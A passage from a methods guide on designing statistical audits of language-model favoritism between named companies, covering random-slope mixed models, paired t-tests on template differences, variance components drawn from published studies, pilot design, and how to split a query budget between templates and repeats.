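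Von Wedel and colleagues, who ran the original study, suggested that repeated answers might count as independent samples because the model is complex and random. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Repeats in fresh conversations may well be independent once the prompt is fixed, since no answer influences the next, but they are not equivalent to answers from different people because they all share that prompt's peculiarities. In a recent audit of how models rate humans and AI, *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, results from odd and even repeats correlated at 0.98, but results from different templates correlated at only 0.53. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes by the number of independent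 units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of outputs.

### Why a random intercept is not enough

Whether adding a random effect for each template solves this problem depends on the kind of random effect. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr et al., 2013) explains the difference with an imaginary test of two cat-food recipes. Some cats eat more than others at every meal, and a random intercept for each cat captures this. Some cats also prefer one of the recipes, so the effect of recipe varies from cat to cat, and a random slope for each cat captures that variation.

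In the audit, the templates correspond to the cats. A random intercept captures how many yeses a template draws for both companies, and a random slope captures how the gap between the companies changes from template to template. In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistics software R, the two models are:

```
answer ~ entity + (1 | template)
answer ~ entity + (1 + entity | template)
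```

The slope variance estimated in the second model is the variance of the gap. It is twice the wording-by-entity variance, so it equals 0.01 in the running example.

Barr and colleagues point out that omitting the intercept reduces a test's power, while omitting the slope produces false positives, because chance differences in the gap look like a real effect. With ten matched templates and 200 repeats, the intercept-only model would give a standard error of 1.4 points and a false-positive rate of about 42 percent, compared with 37 percent for the pooled test. The intercept makes the analysis look more precise by removing the wording variance from the noise, but the estimate is no more precise, because matching had already removed that variance from it.

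Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, use the simpler form. They measured how strongly masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word in a sentence, associate gendered words with traits such as "cautious". Their statistical model has a fixed effect for gender and random intercepts for each template and trait word. This improves on earlier bias studies that treated all templates as equal. But there are only six templates, each with more than a thousand sentences, and the statistical model has no term for a gender gap that differs between templates. It therefore treats sentences from the same template as separate evidence about the gap. Shrestha and colleagues also disregard significant results that explain less than 1 percent of the variance, which screens out trivial differences but not larger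 ones specific to the six templates.

Simulations confirm that more repeats make the problem worse. Barr (2013), *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 units, such as people, and tested an interaction at the 5 percent level. The intercept-only model produced false positives in 17 percent of experiments with four repeats, 27 percent with eight and 40 percent with sixteen. With the slope included, the rate stayed at about 6 percent.

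Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), however, argue in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that fitting every possible random effect can reduce power, and they prefer to keep only those that the data support. But in Barr's simulations, after adjusting for false alarms, the model with the slope had only about three percentage points less power than the model without it.

An audit plan should also include the slope from the start, rather than use the data to decide whether to keep it. In the running example, a trial run with ten templates and 20 repeats would fail to detect the wording-by-entity variance about three times in four. Dropping the slope because such a weak test found nothing would understate the uncertainty in the estimated effect. The exception is an audit with one repeat per template and entity, where nobody can separate the template-by-entity effect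 from sampling error and, as Barr notes, the slope is unnecessary.

Vohra and Ravikiran, whose main model has random intercepts, report that adding random slopes moved their pooled estimates by no more than 0.004. But in a balanced design, adding slopes changes the standard error and not the estimate, so a stable estimate is weak evidence that the interval is wide enough.

### The same test without a mixed model

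When every template has the same number of repeats for each company, the auditor doesn't need special software. It is enough to calculate one difference per template, $d_t$, and run an ordinary t-test on the *T* differences:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\bar d$ is their mean and $s_d$ their standard deviation. The test has *T* − 1 degrees of freedom, which limits power when there are few templates.

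Suppose ten templates with 200 repeats per company give these differences, in percentage points: 5, 9, −12, 18, 2, −7, 21, 11, −3 and 6. The mean is 5.0 and the standard deviation is 10.5, so the standard error is 3.3 points and *t* is 1.5. The *p*-value is about 0.16, whereas the pooled test on the same 4,000 answers gives about 0.002. The spread of the ten differences justifies the t-test's larger *p*-value, since three are negative and two large positive ones supply most of the total.

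*Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) demonstrates that a paired t-test on the cluster averages is equivalent to a mixed model with a random slope. In a simulated data set with 12 clusters of equal size, both gave *t* = 2.51 with 11 degrees of freedom. The results stay close when cluster sizes vary moderately, as they would if a few answers were missing. The t-test also avoids singular fits, which often mean that the software has estimated a variance of zero. In small samples where most of the variance lay within clusters, more than 20 percent of McNabb and Murayama's mixed models had a singular fit.

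Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data*, reply that this overstates the drawbacks of mixed models, since Bayesian versions largely avoid singular fits. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* objects to cluster averages because they discard information. In a balanced audit, this loss doesn't affect the test of favoritism, but it matters for planning the next audit, because $s_d$ mixes wording-by-entity variance with sampling noise and the auditor needs the individual answers to separate them. The t-test is therefore a good choice for the main result, and the mixed model for estimating the variance components or handling very uneven data.

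Young and Matthews applied the same principle, using medical cases instead of templates. In their first study, Google's Gemma 3 rated pain 0.117 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 for patients with Hispanic women's names than for patients with White men's names. Treating the 60 pairs of answers as independent gave a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.20. But the pairs came from only six cases, and resampling whole cases widened the interval to 0.00 to 0.28. In their second study, which had up to 50 cases, they averaged the differences within each case before running any tests.

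### Paraphrases within scenarios

The formula so far covers one scenario, the payroll shortlist. A broader claim needs a sample of scenarios, and the formula then needs another term because the difference between the companies can also vary from one scenario to another.

Let *J* be the number of scenarios, *P* the number of paraphrases of each, and $\sigma_{CE}^2$ the scenario-by-entity variance, which is the variance across scenarios in how a scenario treats one entity in particular. In a matched design,

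$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma_{CE}^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma_{WE}^2}{JP} + \frac{2\sigma_S^2}{JPR}.$$

This follows the pattern of Messing's formula for evaluation pipelines, which divides each variance by the number of separate draws the design averages over. The design has *J* draws of scenarios, *JP* of paraphrases and *JPR* of answers per entity. Effects that a scenario or wording has on both companies cancel as before.

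The running example has no scenario-by-entity variance, so we use 0.01 for illustration, meaning each company's rate shifts by about ten points from scenario to scenario. With ten scenarios, ten paraphrases of each and 20 repeats, the variance is 0.0020 + 0.0001 + 0.0002, and the standard error is 4.8 points. With 100 scenarios, one wording of each and the same total of 4,000 queries, the standard error is 2.2 points.

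An auditor who had ten scenarios but ran the t-test on all 100 template-level differences would also get a standard error of about 2.2 points, less than half the true value, and a false-positive rate of about 36 percent. This is the same problem as pooling repeats, one level higher, and the remedy is again to average, this time taking the mean difference within each scenario and running the t-test on the *J* means. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. *Data analysis in medical education research* describes the same structure in studies that repeatedly test students who learn in groups.

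The formula assumes that each scenario has its own paraphrases. If the auditor attaches the same ten closing questions to every scenario, the audit has only ten draws of closing questions, however many scenarios it uses. If a closing question tends to favor one company across scenarios, the variance this adds needs a separate term, divided by 10 instead of *JP*.

### How the noise divides in model evaluations

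Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same decomposition to comparisons between language models. Let *A* and *B* be the scores of two models on a question *x*, with $\epsilon$ standing for the randomness in their answers. The variance of the difference splits into

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A-B] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A-B]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A-B]\big].$$

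The first part is the paired data variance, which reflects how much the true gap between the models changes from question to question. The second is the paired prediction variance, which comes from the randomness of the answers to a given question. With templates in place of questions and the two companies in place of the two models, the data variance is $2\sigma_{WE}^2$, or 0.01 in the running example, and the prediction variance is $2\sigma_S^2$, or 0.40.

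Wang measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that paired prediction noise typically exceeds paired data noise. Models with similar overall scores tend to do well and badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the variation due to difficulty, but each model's answers to the same question still vary. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the data standard error was usually less than half the prediction standard error. For two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint, it was about one sixth of the prediction standard error on a coding benchmark, which gives a variance ratio of about 1 to 36, close to the 1 to 40 in the running example.

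On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone reduces that to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The relative size of prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, although the total noise was about the same.

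An auditor who estimated wording-by-entity variance from the template-level differences would get too high a value, because those differences also contain sampling noise. In the running example with 20 repeats, their variance is 0.03, of which 0.02 is leftover sampling noise. Wang also corrects for this bias, by subtracting the noise variance. On MATH500 with five answers per question, uncorrected estimates of the data variance were off by about 70 percent even with 2,000 resampled questions. The t-test needs no correction, because leftover sampling noise is part of the uncertainty it must measure.

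All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis does not account for clusters of related questions. A model's treatment of two companies plausibly follows the same pattern, but the finding doesn't establish that. Large prediction noise also doesn't mean that an auditor should spend the budget on repeats, because an auditor can write more templates instead. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a developer who has used them all gains precision by averaging over repeated answers.

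## Estimating the variance components from published studies and a pilot

To calculate the standard error in advance, the auditor needs the sampling variance and the wording-by-entity variance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sampling variance is easy to guess because it lies between 0.16 and 0.25 if the yes rates stay between 20 and 80 percent. The wording-by-entity variance is much harder to guess and could plausibly be several times larger or smaller than the 0.005 in the running example. An auditor can look for it in published studies or measure it in a pilot, a small trial run before the audit. Published studies are of limited help because most report the variance of a different quantity.

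### What recent studies measured

The study of stereotypes by Gan and colleagues is among the closest to an audit. Across five paraphrases of the question, the answer changed at least once in 17.1 percent of 1,600 pairs of a model and a statement. Some of these answers would have changed even if the researchers had repeated one wording five times, so the figure reflects both wording and sampling. They therefore compared three paraphrases with three identical calls on the 320 pairs tested both ways. The answer changed in 10.5 percent of these pairs across the paraphrases and in 6.3 percent across the identical calls. Repetition alone could explain more than half of the changes across the paraphrases.

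Their supplement also compares answers in pairs, which lets us calculate the sampling and wording variances. By the flip-rate formula given earlier, two answers to the same prompt disagree at a rate of twice the sampling variance, and two answers to different wordings disagree at twice the sum of the sampling and wording variances. Answers disagreed 4.17 percent of the time when the prompts were identical and 7.00 percent when the wordings differed, so the sampling variance was about 0.021 and the wording variance about 0.014.

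Most of that 0.014 seems to be specific to individual statements. A model's overall endorsement rate differed by about nine percentage points on average between its highest and lowest wordings, which suggests a standard deviation of about four points and a variance of 0.0016. By this rough calculation, only about a tenth of the wording variance came from shifts shared by all statements. The running example instead assumes a shared shift nine times as large as the entity-specific one. That assumption is defensible because two payroll suppliers in the same sentence are more alike than two stereotypes about different groups, but these data don't support it.

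The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 320 pairs, because the pairs come from only eight models. If the pairs are independent, the gap between 10.5 and 6.3 percent has an interval from 1.0 to 7.5 points. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole models, the interval widened to between −0.5 and 9.0 points.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* has many more repeats. Its researchers asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers per model and prompt. They divided the variance as follows:

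| Source | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same prompt to the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The last row, 10 to 34 percent, corresponds to sampling variance. The originality figure is low partly because each score is an average over the ideas in one answer, typically nearly 50, whereas a single yes or no involves no averaging. The prompt row also doesn't measure wording variance in the audit's sense, because five of the ten prompts used a different strategy, such as assigning the model a creative persona. The interval for the prompt share for originality, 35.8 to 37.1 percent, is misleadingly narrow because the researchers resampled answers within their ten prompts, which doesn't account for the different result that another ten prompts might give.

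Two other studies report very different figures for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. On MMLU, these alterations accounted for more than half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. Across benchmarks, the share was about half for most of the models with downloadable weights and over 25 percent for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. By contrast, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variance on MMLU in Messing's evaluation, which used 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats.

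Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question once, so their figure includes sampling noise, and they describe it as an upper bound. Much of the figure comes from changes that no auditor would make to a template. Typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points, averaged over six benchmarks, but paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, was less stable and lost 5.7 points with paraphrases.

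In Messing's safety benchmark, three judge models decided whether 141 responses were safe, using instructions whose wording varied. The main effect of wording, a shift common to all judges, accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance. The prompt-by-judge interaction, which captures how a wording shifts individual judges differently, accounted for 12.4 percent.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. For each model and question, they calculated the standard deviation of the answers over ten random seeds and over 30 framings of the instructions. The sum of these two standard deviations exceeded the standard deviation between models in 49 of 117 cases. A change of tone alone moved one model 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

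The spread across framings includes shifts shared by all models and shifts specific to one model. Each tone, friendly or combative, tended to push the models in the same direction, so comparing models under the same tone would cancel the shared shifts. The ratio counts the whole spread as noise, so it is too pessimistic for such a comparison.

Messing cites a 2024 study in which Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts and found a 76-point spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Such a spread tends to grow with the number of formats tried, so it cannot replace a variance in a power calculation.

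### Why the shares disagree

The tasks and models differ, but even a single audit can produce very different shares. The table divides the variance in the running example in four ways:

| Variance of | Wording | Wording-by-entity | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Northgate's yes rate, 10 templates, 200 repeats | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Difference between the companies, 10 templates, 200 repeats | 0% | 83% | 17% |
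| Difference between the companies, 100 templates, 20 repeats | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The model behaves identically in all four rows. Averaging over 200 repeats nearly removes the sampling noise from Northgate's rate, and subtracting Ellerby's rate from it removes the wording variance.

This explains much of the disagreement about MMLU. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of single answers into components, so every question that flips between right and wrong counts. Messing divides the variance of the average score over 200 questions, where these flips largely cancel out. In Messing's safety data, repeats were likewise a large source of variance for individual responses but contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance of the mean.

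The share of variance due to wording also depends on the scale. It rose from 2.7 to 6.1 percent when Messing refitted the MMLU model on the log-odds scale. An auditor should therefore look for variances in squared percentage points, along with the study design, and should not put a published percentage into a power formula.

### The component that few studies report

None of these figures is a wording-by-entity variance for named companies, parties or states. The closest are the prompt-by-judge and prompt-by-model interactions, at around 12 percent. These describe how differently two models react to a wording, which may have little to do with how one model reacts to two names.

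*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) shows why the figure is often missing. It divides the variance of a model's responses into a part due to what the user wants, a part due to how the user phrases it, and a residual. In an audit that compares companies, these would correspond to the effects of the company's name, the wording and sampling. But the phrasing part includes all the variance between prompts with the same intention. In the running example it would be 0.05, and only 0.005 of that, the wording-by-entity variance, matters in a matched audit.

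To isolate that part, researchers must use the same templates with every entity and measure how the gap changes from template to template. Audits that swap names within fixed templates already collect such data and could report the variance without collecting more. Few report it, although Vohra and Ravikiran did test whether rewording changed the effect of a name.

### What temperature changes

Sampling variance measured at one temperature does not apply at another. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit in 1,000 separate conversations at each of three temperatures. It answered 7 every time at temperature 0, about 70 percent of the time at its default of 0.7, and about 40 percent of the time at 1.5. If 7 is coded as 1 and any other digit as 0, the sampling variances are 0, 0.21 and 0.24, respectively.

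The preference for 7 fell by 30 points between the last two temperature settings, while the sampling variance hardly changed. Raising the temperature weakened the bias but did not remove it, since an unbiased choice would produce a 7 only 10 percent of the time. When asked to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, the model still picked Biden more than half the time at a temperature of 1.5.

Messing found that temperature contributed almost nothing to the variance of the average safety score. The two results are compatible because temperature can change how much answers scatter without moving their average. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the models with downloadable weights on the 30 framings at temperature 0 and with the ten seeds at temperature 1, so the sum of those two spreads does not describe the model at either setting.

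The data Gan and colleagues collected at a temperature of zero still give a sampling variance of 0.021. This is about a tenth of the value in the running example, but it exceeds the variance that wording added in the same study. Messing also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that accuracy at temperature zero could have a standard deviation of up to nine points between runs.

Researchers can miss sampling noise if their method suppresses it. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded a sampling spread of exactly zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every question. They ran it at deterministic settings because Anthropic's interface does not accept a seed, and they warn that the true spread is probably larger.

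### Running a pilot

A pilot should copy the planned audit on a smaller scale. The auditor draws templates at random from the pool written for the audit and uses each one with both Northgate and Ellerby. Picking templates for how different or similar they look would make the variance estimate too high or too low. Sending the calls in random order also helps keep a change on the provider's servers from affecting one company more than the other.

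Each repeat of a prompt needs a new conversation. When Vo and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random digit in one conversation, the model had its earlier answers in context and gave each digit about 10 percent of the time. Because those answers depend on one another, their variance is a poor estimate of the variance among answers that separate users would get.

The auditor can then estimate the variances by subtraction. Let $\hat p_{te}$ be the share of yeses among the *R* answers about company *e* on template *t*. The sampling variance is the average, over all templates and both companies, of

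$$\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_{te}(1-\hat p_{te}).$$

The fraction in front corrects for estimating the yes rate from the same answers. If 30 of 40 answers are yes, the result is 0.192.

The next step is to take the difference between the companies on each template and calculate the variance of these differences, $s_d^2$. Subtracting the leftover sampling noise, as Wang does with benchmarks, gives

$$2\hat\sigma_{WE}^2 = s_d^2 - \frac{2\hat\sigma_S^2}{R}.$$

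Suppose a pilot has 25 templates and 40 repeats, the differences have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, and the sampling variance is 0.20. Then $s_d^2$ is 0.020. Sampling noise that remains after averaging the repeats accounts for 0.010 of this, and the other 0.010 is the variance of the gap. Half of that, 0.005, is the wording-by-entity variance. The wording variance is the covariance between the two companies' yes rates across templates. It isn't needed to plan a matched audit, but it shows how much precision matching adds.

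The alternative is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, which Messing, Żatuchin and the creative-tasks researchers all used. It chooses the variances under which the data are most probable, after allowing for the average yes rates that the model also had to estimate. In the notation of lme4, the statistical package mentioned earlier, the model is:

```
answer ~ entity + (1 | template) + (1 | template:entity)
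```

The two random terms give the wording variance and the wording-by-entity variance, and the residual gives the sampling variance. If every template has the same number of repeats, REML and subtraction agree as long as no estimate is negative. REML is more convenient when some answers are missing. When subtraction gives a negative estimate, the software usually reports zero. This means that the variance was indistinguishable from sampling noise in the pilot, and an auditor should not plan as though it were zero.

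Either estimate needs an interval, which the auditor can compute by resampling whole templates with replacement, keeping each template's answers for both companies together, and repeating the calculation a few thousand times. Resampling individual answers would hide the uncertainty that comes from having few templates, as it did in the creative-tasks study.

In a pilot with 25 templates and 40 repeats, the estimate of favoritism itself has a standard error of 2.8 points. That is too imprecise for the estimate to replace the planned five-point effect in the power analysis.

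### Why a pilot needs repeats

With one answer per template and company, as noted earlier, nobody can separate the wording-by-entity variance from sampling noise. Even with a few repeats, the estimate is poor, because the error in a sample variance is proportional to the whole variance and not just to the part of interest. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated gap variance is approximately

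$$\left(2\sigma_{WE}^2 + \frac{2\sigma_S^2}{R}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{T-1}}.$$

This leaves out the error in the sampling variance itself, which is usually small because that estimate uses every answer.

With 40 templates and 5 repeats, the leftover noise is 0.080, so the standard error is 0.090 × 0.226, or about 0.020. That is twice the true value of 0.010, so the pilot is useless for this purpose. With 25 templates and 40 repeats, the leftover noise is 0.010 and the standard error is 0.020 × 0.289, or about 0.006. The second pilot uses five times as many queries, so the table also compares designs with the same number of queries. The intervals are those a pilot would give if its estimate equaled the true value.

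| Pilot | Queries | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap variance | Chance of an estimate of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 templates, 5 repeats | 400 | 0.020 | 0 to 0.068 | 1 in 3 |
| 8 templates, 25 repeats | 400 | 0.014 | 0 to 0.092 | 1 in 4 |
| 200 templates, 5 repeats | 2,000 | 0.009 | 0 to 0.031 | 1 in 8 |
| 25 templates, 40 repeats | 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.002 to 0.029 | 1 in 50 |

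No pilot with 400 queries works well. For a fixed number of queries, the standard error is smallest when the leftover noise equals the gap variance, which happens at

$$R = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_{WE}^2},$$

or 40 repeats in the running example. The auditor does not know this ratio in advance, but a guess that is wrong by a factor of two raises the standard error by only about 6 percent.

Messing is more optimistic about small pilots. In simulations, the method always identified the change that would improve precision most. But finding the largest source of variance is easier than measuring a small one, and an auditor whose sampling variance is forty times the wording-by-entity variance has to measure a small one. A 2,000-query pilot would also use half of the 4,000-query budget. Such a pilot makes most sense when several audits will share the same templates, or when a plan written beforehand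 includes the pilot's answers in the final analysis.

### A caution from the Dice Roll Method

Żatuchin's Dice Roll Method shows how little a pilot with five prompts can establish. One of its data sets has five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts, each of which Google's Gemini answered ten times. The outcome is the number of brands in an answer, on a logarithmic scale. Żatuchin reports a reliability coefficient,

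$$G = \frac{\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2/n},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2$ is the variance between the versions' true averages, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance between repeats and *n* is the number of repeats. The coefficient is the share of the variation in measured averages that reflects real differences between the versions.

With five repeats, the coefficient was 0.27, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The low estimate suggests that the version hardly matters, but the interval is also consistent with about half of the variation being real. In 35 percent of the bootstrap samples, the estimated variance between versions was zero. The versions also differed in who was to receive the gift, so even a precise estimate would not have isolated the effect of wording. For 250 different questions about brands, the coefficient with five repeats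 was 0.96, because different questions produce different numbers of brands.

The paper's first version had recommended fixed numbers of repeats, with reliabilities of 0.58 for five, 0.74 for ten and 0.81 for fifteen. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. A later step in the analysis notebook had replaced the loaded study files with the output of a data generator. The corrected version instead recommends a pilot, followed by

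$$n = \frac{4\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_{\text{cell}}^2}$$

repeats to reach a reliability of 0.80. For the gift question, this gives 56 repeats, with a lower bound of 19 and no finite upper bound. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company whose commercial product implements the protocol, and all five reanalyzed data sets come from the same research group. In a test on three outside collections of data, the predictions held in 37 of 39 cases.

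The rule also aims to make each template's gap reliable on its own, whereas an auditor testing for favoritism only needs a reliable average over templates. Applied to the gaps between Northgate and Ellerby, the rule would require 160 repeats per template and company.

An imprecise variance estimate can be good enough for that average if the audit has many templates. The better 2,000-query pilot narrows the gap variance only to between 0.002 and 0.029. With 10 templates and 200 repeats, the standard error could then be anything from 2.0 to 5.5 points. With 100 templates and 20 repeats, it would be between 1.5 and 2.2 points, and the auditor could plan for 2.2.

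## Splitting a fixed query budget between templates and repeats

An imprecise variance estimate is tolerable with 100 templates but not with ten, so how an auditor divides 4,000 queries between templates and repeats can matter more than how well the auditor knows the variances.

### When templates cost nothing

Every template uses 2*R* queries, *R* for each company, so *N* = 2*TR*. Replacing *TR* with *N*/2 in the variance formula for a matched design gives

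$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2\sigma_{WE}^2}{T} + \frac{4\sigma_S^2}{N}.$$

The sampling term no longer contains *T* or *R*, so an estimate from 4,000 answers has the same sampling noise whether the answers come from ten templates or 2,000. Only the wording-by-entity term depends on the split, and it is smallest when *T* is as large as possible. If valid templates took no effort to produce, the best design would use each one once per company.

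| Templates | Repeats per company | Wording-by-entity term | Sampling term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.000005 | 0.0002 | 0.0143 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | 0.0158 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0173 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0265 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0346 |

With a budget of 4,000 queries, going from 10 templates to 100 halves the standard error, from 3.5 to 1.7 percentage points. Going from 100 to 2,000 lowers it only to 1.4 points. Sampling noise alone contributes 1.4 points, and no split of the budget can get below that. Template variance and sampling variance are equal at 50 templates with 40 repeats each, where the standard error is 2.0 points. Above 50 templates, template variance is the smaller of the two, so reducing it further has less effect on the standard error.

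The first row also assumes that the 2,000 templates are independent draws, which is hard to achieve for a question as narrow as a payroll shortlist. In *Position*, a paper on what AI evaluations measure, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that phrasings from the same people or the same pipeline share habits of style and structure. For example, the 50 sneaker messages that Helm and Priebe generated with a model include "I'm considering buying sneakers", "I'm considering buying a pair of sneakers" and "I'm considering purchasing a pair of sneakers".

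Suppose the 2,000 templates are 100 distinct wordings with 20 near-copies of each, and near-copies shift the gap between the companies by the same amount. The standard error is then 1.7 points, the same as with 100 templates and 20 repeats. Near-copies are thus no worse than repeats, but a t-test on all 2,000 differences would put the standard error too low, at 1.4 points. The auditor should average the differences across the near-copies of each wording before running the test, or write fewer templates that clearly differ.

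### When templates cost something

Someone has to write each template and check that it asks the same question as the others. Let $c_T$ be the cost of one template and $c_Q$ the cost of one query. The audit then costs

$$C = T\,(c_T + 2Rc_Q).$$

Solving this for *T* and putting the result into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2}{C}\,(c_T + 2Rc_Q)\left(\sigma_{WE}^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{R}\right).$$

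When the brackets are multiplied out, two terms depend on *R*. One is $2Rc_Q\sigma_{WE}^2$, which grows with *R* because repeats use up money that could have paid for templates. The other is $c_T\sigma_S^2/R$, which shrinks because repeats make better use of each template. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_Q}\cdot\frac{\sigma_S^2}{2\sigma_{WE}^2}}.$$

In the running example, the second fraction is 0.20/0.01, or 20. If a template costs as much as 5 queries, the best *R* is the square root of 100, which is 10. If it costs as much as 50 queries, the best *R* is about 32. When the formula gives a value below one, the auditor uses one repeat. The total budget does not appear in the formula, so an auditor with a larger budget should add templates and keep the number of repeats the same.

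The next table gives the standard error, in percentage points, when templates and queries together may cost as much as 4,000 queries.

| Repeats per company | Free templates | Template costs 5 queries | Template costs 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

One repeat is the best choice in the first column and by far the worst in the last, where the auditor would spend 96 percent of the budget on 77 templates and query the model with each one only twice. With 32 repeats, the same budget covers 35 templates, but the estimate is almost three times as precise.

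Realistic cost ratios vary a lot. The screening procedure from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* took three model calls per rewrite and rejected about 8 percent of the rewrites. If those calls cost the same as audit queries, an accepted template costs as much as a little over 3 queries, and the best *R* is 8. Human checking costs far more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the price of a human judgment at $5 and that of a model judgment at a cent or less. If an expert charges $5 to check a template and a query costs a cent, the ratio is 500 and the best *R* is 100. Using the same templates for more entities or for later audits spreads this cost.

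The formula also depends on the variances, which the auditor knows only roughly. The pilot with 25 templates and 40 repeats put the gap variance, $2\sigma_{WE}^2$, between 0.002 and 0.029, so at 5 queries per template, the best *R* could be anywhere from 6 to 22. But an auditor who uses 10 repeats gets a standard error at most about 3 percent above the lowest achievable, wherever the true value lies in that range. A rough estimate of the variances is therefore enough to choose the number of repeats, though not to predict the standard error.

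### Tests of the advice

The closest published test comes from Helm and Priebe, who showed that standard tests fail when simulated shoppers all read the same paraphrases, and proposed one that works. For each paraphrase, their test averages the difference between two messages over all shoppers and repeats. The test statistic is the mean of these averages. The test then flips the sign of each average at random, recalculates the mean, and does this many times. The *p*-value is the share of recalculated means at least as far from zero as the original. Like the t-test on template differences, this test counts each paraphrase, not each answer, as one observation.

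Helm and Priebe simulated the power of this test under eight ways of dividing a budget among personas (the simulated shoppers), paraphrases and repeats. A ratio of 1:10:1 gave the highest power in nearly all settings. With a budget of 10,000 answers per message, this means 10 personas, 100 paraphrases and 10 repeats. They set the total wording variance to 1 or 10 on the log-odds scale, and the share of it common to all personas to 10 or 50 percent. These four combinations roughly span the values they had estimated for real models. A larger common share lowered power considerably, whereas the total variance had a fairly small effect.

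They also measured power on real answers by testing whether models preferred sneakers or boots. With 50 personas, 5 paraphrases and 5 repeats, the test detected a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model's preference 49 percent of the time. Raising the repeats to 20 left power at 49 percent, but raising the paraphrases to 20 instead, which takes the same number of queries, increased it to 100 percent. With 20 paraphrases, 5 repeats and only 10 personas, which takes a fifth as many queries, power was 85 percent.

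These gains are probably larger than an auditor of Northgate would see. Five paraphrases allow only 32 patterns of signs, and the two most extreme make up 6.25 percent of them, so a test that used every pattern could not reach significance at the 5 percent level. The reported power with five paraphrases is above zero presumably because the researchers drew patterns at random. Some of the advantage of 20 paraphrases therefore comes from avoiding this limit. The sneaker and boot messages also had separate lists of paraphrases, so the wording variance did not cancel as it would in a matched audit.

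Gan and colleagues compared using many templates with using just one in *BiAxisBias*. They had each model's responses to 200 stereotypes under 360 templates, and they treated the average over all of these as the correct score. They then drew small audits of 200 responses per model from these data, 10,000 times for each of three designs. The first design put all 200 stereotypes into one randomly chosen template. The second picked 200 combinations of template and stereotype at random. The third was stratified, dividing the responses almost evenly among the 18 conditions that the templates fell into.

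| Design, 200 responses per model | Mean error of the score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random coverage | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Stratified coverage | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Almost all the improvement came from covering many templates, and stratifying added very little. The mean error fell gradually as coverage increased, from 6.28 points with 4 conditions to 3.80 with 9.

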